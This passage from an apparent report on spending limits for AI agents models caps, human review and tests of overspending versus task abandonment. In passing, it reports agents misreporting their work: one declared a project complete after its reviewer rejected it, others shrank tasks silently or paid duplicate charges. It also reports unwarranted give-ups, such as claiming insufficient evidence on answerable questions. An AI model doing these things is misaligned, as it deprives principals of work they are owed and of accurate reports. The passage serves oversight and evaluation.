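Suppose only one unanswered pause in a hundred is an emergency like the migration. The allowance then saves an average of $6.27 per pause. Even if the agent wasted the full $5 in each of the other 99, the average loss would be $4.95 per pause, so the allowance would still be worthwhile. If the agent wasted a $50 allowance equally often, the loss would far exceed the savings.

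### Costs that fall on other people

Some costs fall on other people and don't appear in the principal's budget. Suppose that in the $60 task, the agent plans to spend part of the remaining $9 on emailing detailed questions to 40 outside suppliers. Sending the emails costs a few cents. If each supplier takes ten minutes to reply and their time is worth $30 an hour, the replies cost the suppliers $200 in total. The principal would still gain $33 on average, but the principal and suppliers together would lose $167.

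The principal's consent isn't enough in this case, since the suppliers haven't agreed to anything. Cost limits can make the problem worse, because an agent short of tokens can save money by shifting work to other people. It might ask a customer to repeat a long series of checks, or send a colleague questions it could have answered with a search.

The agent should arguably have some discretion here too. It may have the only count of the people it is about to bother, and the principal has little reason to ask for it. The agent could group its questions into one message, slow down its requests to a small website, or decline to send the 40 emails until the principal has seen how much work they would create for the suppliers.

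However, the agent can't measure well how much of other people's time it takes up, and almost every useful task takes some. An agent free to weigh burdens on others could drop a task because it might annoy someone, which would still be unilateral abandonment. The principal, not the agent, also has to answer complaints and can change the company's practices. It is safer to let the agent choose a gentler method without asking, but require it to check in before giving up any part of the task for other people's sake.

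Software can limit or account for some of the demands a task places on other people. It can cap the number of emails an agent sends per day or the requests it makes per minute to any one website. It can also add an assumed charge for other people's time to the projected total. At $5 per email, two emails would raise the projection for this task from $24 to $34. If the agent had to check in at three times the $10 estimate, the two emails would put it over that $30 threshold.

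## Testing whether the limits prevent both overspending and abandonment

A spending limit can fail even when its settings are correct. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about software that bounds an agent's spending before a run starts, reports a defect in that software. Everything an operator could inspect was correct, and the defect would have cost money if the agent hadn't been running a demonstration. A principal should therefore deliberately make an agent reach its limits, and check its spending against the provider's bill instead of relying on the software's own total.

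### Six tests before deployment

Each test needs a task whose correct outcome is known in advance. Many of the tests can be cheap, because the meter and the cap can be tested with a stand-in for the model provider that returns prepared replies and invented token counts, but tests of the agent's judgement need the real model.

| Test | Right outcome | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns the same error forever | The agent reports the error, or a limit stops it | Spending passes the cap, or the agent gives up after one error |
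| Ten sub-agents start calls when the budget is nearly gone | The calls that fit go ahead and the others wait | The total passes the cap, or no call starts |
| The agent wants twenty $49 purchases, with a $430 limit on the running total | It asks before the ninth | All twenty go through, or it pays for the same thing twice |
| A sound task costs four times its estimate | The agent checks in, then finishes once the principal agrees | It overspends or stops without asking, or presents part of the work as the whole |
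| The budget is far too small for the task | The agent says so early and asks | It spends the budget first, or shrinks the task without saying so |
| Nobody answers a check-in | The agent leaves things safe, tries the second contact and waits | It treats silence as approval, closes the task or keeps spending |

Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue, so the first test matters most. It should have a second version in which the tool fails five times and then works. A limit that stops every agent at the third error would pass the original test but cause false aborts in ordinary use.

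A test of the sub-agents could set a $10 cap and have ten sub-agents each request a 40-cent call at the same moment, when the agent has already spent $9. Only two calls fit under the cap, for a total of $9.80, and if all ten go ahead, the total is $13. The tester should also cut the connection during a call to see what happens to the money reserved for it. The software described in *Agent libOS* (2026) releases the reservation if it can confirm that the call never started, and charges the full amount if it can't tell.

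The test should also confirm that new sub-agents share their parent's budget. They do in the design from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), which refers any request the budget can't support to the owner. Timing faults may appear in only some runs, so this test needs many repetitions. At 95 per cent confidence, a fault could still occur in almost one run in ten after 30 clean runs, and it takes about 300 clean runs to lower that limit to one in a hundred.

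The small purchases should include one from a seller who asks to be paid twice. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the repeat requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

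In one of these tasks, the repeat charge was a tenth of a cent. Opus refused it, bought the same data elsewhere for a whole cent and passed with a total of $0.022. Sonnet paid and failed with a total of $0.013. The client would have saved money with Sonnet that day, though perhaps not for long once sellers learned that it paid twice. Both totals were within the budget, but software that compares each charge with earlier receipts would have caught the duplicate. (The benchmark comes from BlockRun, a company that operates the gateway used in the tests.)

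The contract review works well as the expensive task if the tester hides the clause in both contract 12 and contract 390. A report that finds only the first one probably comes from an agent that stopped early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that each finished after spending less than half of their budget for model calls. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. The paper suggests that agents may misjudge what they can do in the time available, so a tester shouldn't assume that an agent stopped early because of its budget.

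The test with too small a budget is more informative if it is repeated with budgets just above and well above the known cost. *EcoAgent-Bench* did this with GPT-5.4 on 115 questions that required an expensive research tool. Using the tool brought the cost of a question to about 322 units. With a budget of 202 units, the agent never bought the tool. With 370 units it bought the tool for one question, and with 644 units for three. An agent like this looks disciplined under the small budget, but raising the budget barely helps.

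An agent can overspend while waiting for an answer. If an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens checks for a reply every minute, each check costs about 2 cents at the cached price given earlier, or about $76 over a 63-hour weekend. Ordinary software should watch for a reply and wake the agent when one arrives. The tester should also answer late to see whether the agent resumes from the right place.

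### Measuring both failures

The same measures can serve for the tests and for later use:

- **Money spent past the cap:** the bill minus the cap for each run that went over, reported as an average and a maximum.
- **Money spent on failed runs:** everything spent on runs that produced no usable result, including runs that a limit stopped.
- **Share of sound tasks cut off:** sound tasks that a limit ended, divided by all sound tasks started.
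- **Share of stops made without asking:** unfinished tasks that the agent ended on its own, divided by all tasks that it ended or paused unfinished.
- **Reviews per day:** the number of requests that reach a person, along with the share that the person decides wrongly.
- **Waiting time:** the time from question to answer, reported as a median and for the slowest tenth.

The meaning of a false-abort rate depends on its denominator, and Lin and colleagues, for instance, calculate theirs per check rather than per run. It is also hard to know which stopped tasks were sound. One way to find out is to let a random sample continue under a higher cap, much as Smékal did by rerunning the tasks that a step limit had stopped.

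The test also needs to define how much of a failed run's cost counts as waste. Chen and colleagues count the whole cost of a failed payment task, so a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent can make an entire run count as waste. That rule is simple and strict, but a principal who can still use the result should count only the part of the cost that was useless.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests recording why a system stopped, such as missing evidence, an exhausted budget or excessive risk. This record won't reveal when an agent wrongly reports its work as finished, so the principal still needs to audit a sample of finished runs.

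*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests wait for review, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent. It also recommends planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. Planting good requests would also reveal mistaken refusals. When reviewers have too many requests, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

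Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask may lower its performance. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a limit of one question reduced the demand on users' attention by 73 per cent but lowered the average task score by 7.1 points. A limit of three reduced the demand by 36 per cent and lowered the score by 2.8 points.

### Four policies on the same 1,000 runs

Suppose a company starts 1,000 runs of the example workload, whose costs have a median of $4 and a long tail. Without spending limits, 980 would finish, each producing a result worth $60. The other 20 would loop until somebody noticed, by which time each would have cost $500.

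With no limit, the 980 sound runs produce results worth $60 each, or $58,800 in total. These runs cost an average of $6.595 each, or $6,463 in total, and the 20 loops cost $500 each, or $10,000 in total. The net value is $42,337.

With a cap of *c* dollars that kills the run, the share of sound runs that finish is Φ(*z*), where *z* = ln(*c*/4). Their average cost, including those killed, is

6.595 × Φ(*z* − 1) + *c* × (1 − Φ(*z*)).

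With a $20 cap, *z* is 1.609 and Φ(*z*) is 0.946, so 927 sound runs finish and produce $55,639. The average cost per sound run is 6.595 × 0.729 + 20 × 0.054 = $5.88, or $5,764 for all 980. The loops cost another $400. The same steps give the figures for a $45 cap, which was about the best for this workload in the earlier calculation.

The last policy pauses any run that reaches $20 and sends it to a reviewer, who always recognises a loop and lets every sound run finish. Each review costs $5. About 53 sound runs and all 20 loops reach $20, so the reviews cost $363 in total.

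| Policy | Sound tasks finished | Value | Spent on sound tasks | Spent on loops | Reviews | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 980 | $58,800 | $6,463 | $10,000 | – | $42,337 |
| Kill at $20 | 927 | $55,639 | $5,764 | $400 | – | $49,475 |
| Kill at $45 | 972 | $58,344 | $6,302 | $900 | – | $51,142 |
| Pause at $20, perfect review | 980 | $58,800 | $6,463 | $400 | $363 | $51,574 |

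If reviews were free, pausing would leave $51,937, which is $795 more than the $45 cap leaves. That difference is $10.94 for each of the 72.7 reviews, so pausing is better only if a review costs less than about $11, or roughly eight minutes of an engineer's time at $80 an hour.

Most of the benefit comes from having a reasonable limit. The $45 cap gains about $8,800 over no limit, and the perfect reviewer adds only about $430 more. In this example, a company that can't staff a review queue loses little if it sets the cap well.

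### Why savings alone hide abandonment

The $20 cap has the lowest spending in the table, saving 63 per cent compared with no limit, while the $45 cap and the pause each save 56 per cent. But the $20 cap leaves the company at least $1,600 worse off than either alternative, so ranking the limits by savings alone would be misleading. A $1 cap would save 94 per cent, but only about 81 tasks would be finished.

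AWS recommends reporting the cost per completed task alongside spending. By this measure, the $1 cap is the worst, at about $12 per task, but the $20 cap still looks better than the $45 cap, at $6.65 compared with $7.41. The 45 extra tasks completed under the $45 cap cost about $23 each, which raises the average, but they are still worth completing because each result is worth $60.

An agent that gives up on its own distorts the figures in the same way. Suppose it abandons 5 per cent of the sound tasks as soon as they start. Spending falls by $323, but the company loses results worth $2,940. The net loss of about $2,600 is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the three limits, yet the spending report would show only the $323 saving.

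In *EcoAgent-Bench*, GPT-5.4 spent an average of 97 units per task, compared with 207 for Claude Sonnet, but it met the benchmark's standard on only 3.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 24.0 per cent for Sonnet. GPT-5.4 therefore spent about 2,500 units per success, and Sonnet about 860. GPT-5.4 also reported insufficient evidence on 47 per cent of the questions that had an answer.

The benchmark scores tasks that mostly call for more spending separately from those that call for restraint, then reports the worse score. A scripted policy that always bought expensive research succeeded on 76.3 per cent of all tasks but only 12.2 per cent of those that called for restraint. A company could score its own test tasks the same way, so that an agent that habitually spends too little or too much doesn't get a good score.

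### Reviewer errors and the value of the task

Reviewers can mistakenly stop a sound run or let a loop continue. A sound run that has reached $20 needs another $13 on average, so stopping it loses about $47. Letting a loop run from $20 to $500 loses $480. The table uses the same rate for both errors. The last column adds a hard cap that stops any run at $100.

| Error rate | Pause at $20 | Pause at $20, kill at $100 |
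|---|---|---|
| 0% | $51,600 | $51,600 |
| 5% | $51,000 | $51,400 |
| 10% | $50,400 | $51,200 |
| 20% | $49,200 | $50,700 |
| 40% | $46,700 | $49,900 |

Without the hard cap, the pause does worse than the $45 cap once the reviewer's error rate reaches 3.6 per cent. Adding the hard cap raises that threshold to about 10 per cent. The hard cap does almost no harm when the reviewer is perfect, so there is little reason to leave it out.

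An error rate of 40 per cent is plausible. Across the three groups in Yan's experiment, participants approved between 40 and 67 per cent of the actions they saw that went beyond the day's goals. A loop should be easier to recognise than an unwanted purchase because the report would show no progress. A company can check this by planting a few loops in its own queue.

The value of the task changes the ranking as well. These figures again assume perfect $5 reviews.

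| Policy | $20 task | $60 task | $200 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $3,100 | $42,300 | $179,500 |
| Kill at $20 | $12,400 | $49,500 | $179,300 |
| Kill at $45 | $12,200 | $51,100 | $187,300 |
| Pause at $20 | $12,400 | $51,600 | $188,800 |

For a task worth $20, the three limits perform almost equally well, and a review is hardly worthwhile. Once a task is worth more than about $195, the $20 cap loses more by abandoning tasks than it saves by stopping loops. Reviews also become more worthwhile as the task's value rises. For a $200 task, the best cap that ends the task is about $67, and pausing for a review is better than using that cap as long as the review costs less than about $19.

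### What the example assumes away

The result depends heavily on the $500 figure. If somebody noticed each loop once it had spent $100, having no limit would leave about $50,300, more than the $20 cap leaves. The example also treats loops as independent, but one broken tool could send every run into a loop on the same day.

These figures assume that killing a run costs only the lost result and that pausing one costs only the review. If each killed run also needed $10 of cleanup, that would cost another $727 under the $20 cap and $276 under the $45 cap. If each pause caused a delay costing $6, the $5 reviews would no longer be worthwhile. Killing a run would do less harm if its partial results were usable.

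Every run in the example either succeeds or loops. Real agents also finish with wrong answers, give up, or behave differently when they know about a limit. The example also assumes that the company knows the cost distribution and the share of loops.

### Experiments on whole policies

No experiment or field study from 2026 appears to compare no limit, a cap that shuts the agent down, and a pause for human review on the same tasks. AWS recommends slowing agents gradually and requiring approvals instead of shutting them down, but its recommendation is not evidence that this works better. Slowing an agent stuck in a loop from $20 an hour to $5 gives people four times as long to notice it before it wastes a given amount, but if nobody looks, it eventually wastes just as much.

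*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this, with 5,835 runs of coding agents on small repair tasks. In the main experiment, an open model ran four times on each of 136 tasks under each condition. With only a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, it solved the task in 73.5 per cent of runs and used an average of 10,088 tokens. A cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, reduced the success rate to 53.5 per cent and average use to 630 tokens.

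The cap cut tokens per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but the extra tasks solved without it took about 47,000 tokens each, or 19 cents at the earlier input price of $4 per million. If a repair is worth much more than that, a higher cap would have been better. On a smaller set of tasks, raising the cap from one attempt to four increased the success rate from 63.0 to 82.4 per cent.

Telling the agent about the cap raised its success rate by 4.4 percentage points compared with saying nothing, but an unrelated sentence of similar length raised it by 7.2 points. A team testing a new budget message should therefore compare it with both an unrelated message and no message. Nabi and colleagues did not test a pause or a human reviewer, and they call for long field experiments in companies where people can override caps and restart stopped runs.

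*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) compared paid access to data with and without spending rules. Limits of $10 per request and $100 per day cut spending from $550 to $400 and the success rate from 66.7 to 52.8 per cent. The success rate covers all requests, including forged and reused payment tokens that the system should refuse, so it doesn't show how many legitimate purchases the limits blocked. The requests came from scripts, and no person reviewed them.

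A company can test the policies itself by assigning tasks to them at random. In the example workload, it would need about 650 runs under each policy to reliably distinguish no limit from the $45 cap. It would need about 21,000 runs under each to distinguish the $45 cap from the pause, because the two differ by only 43 cents per run.
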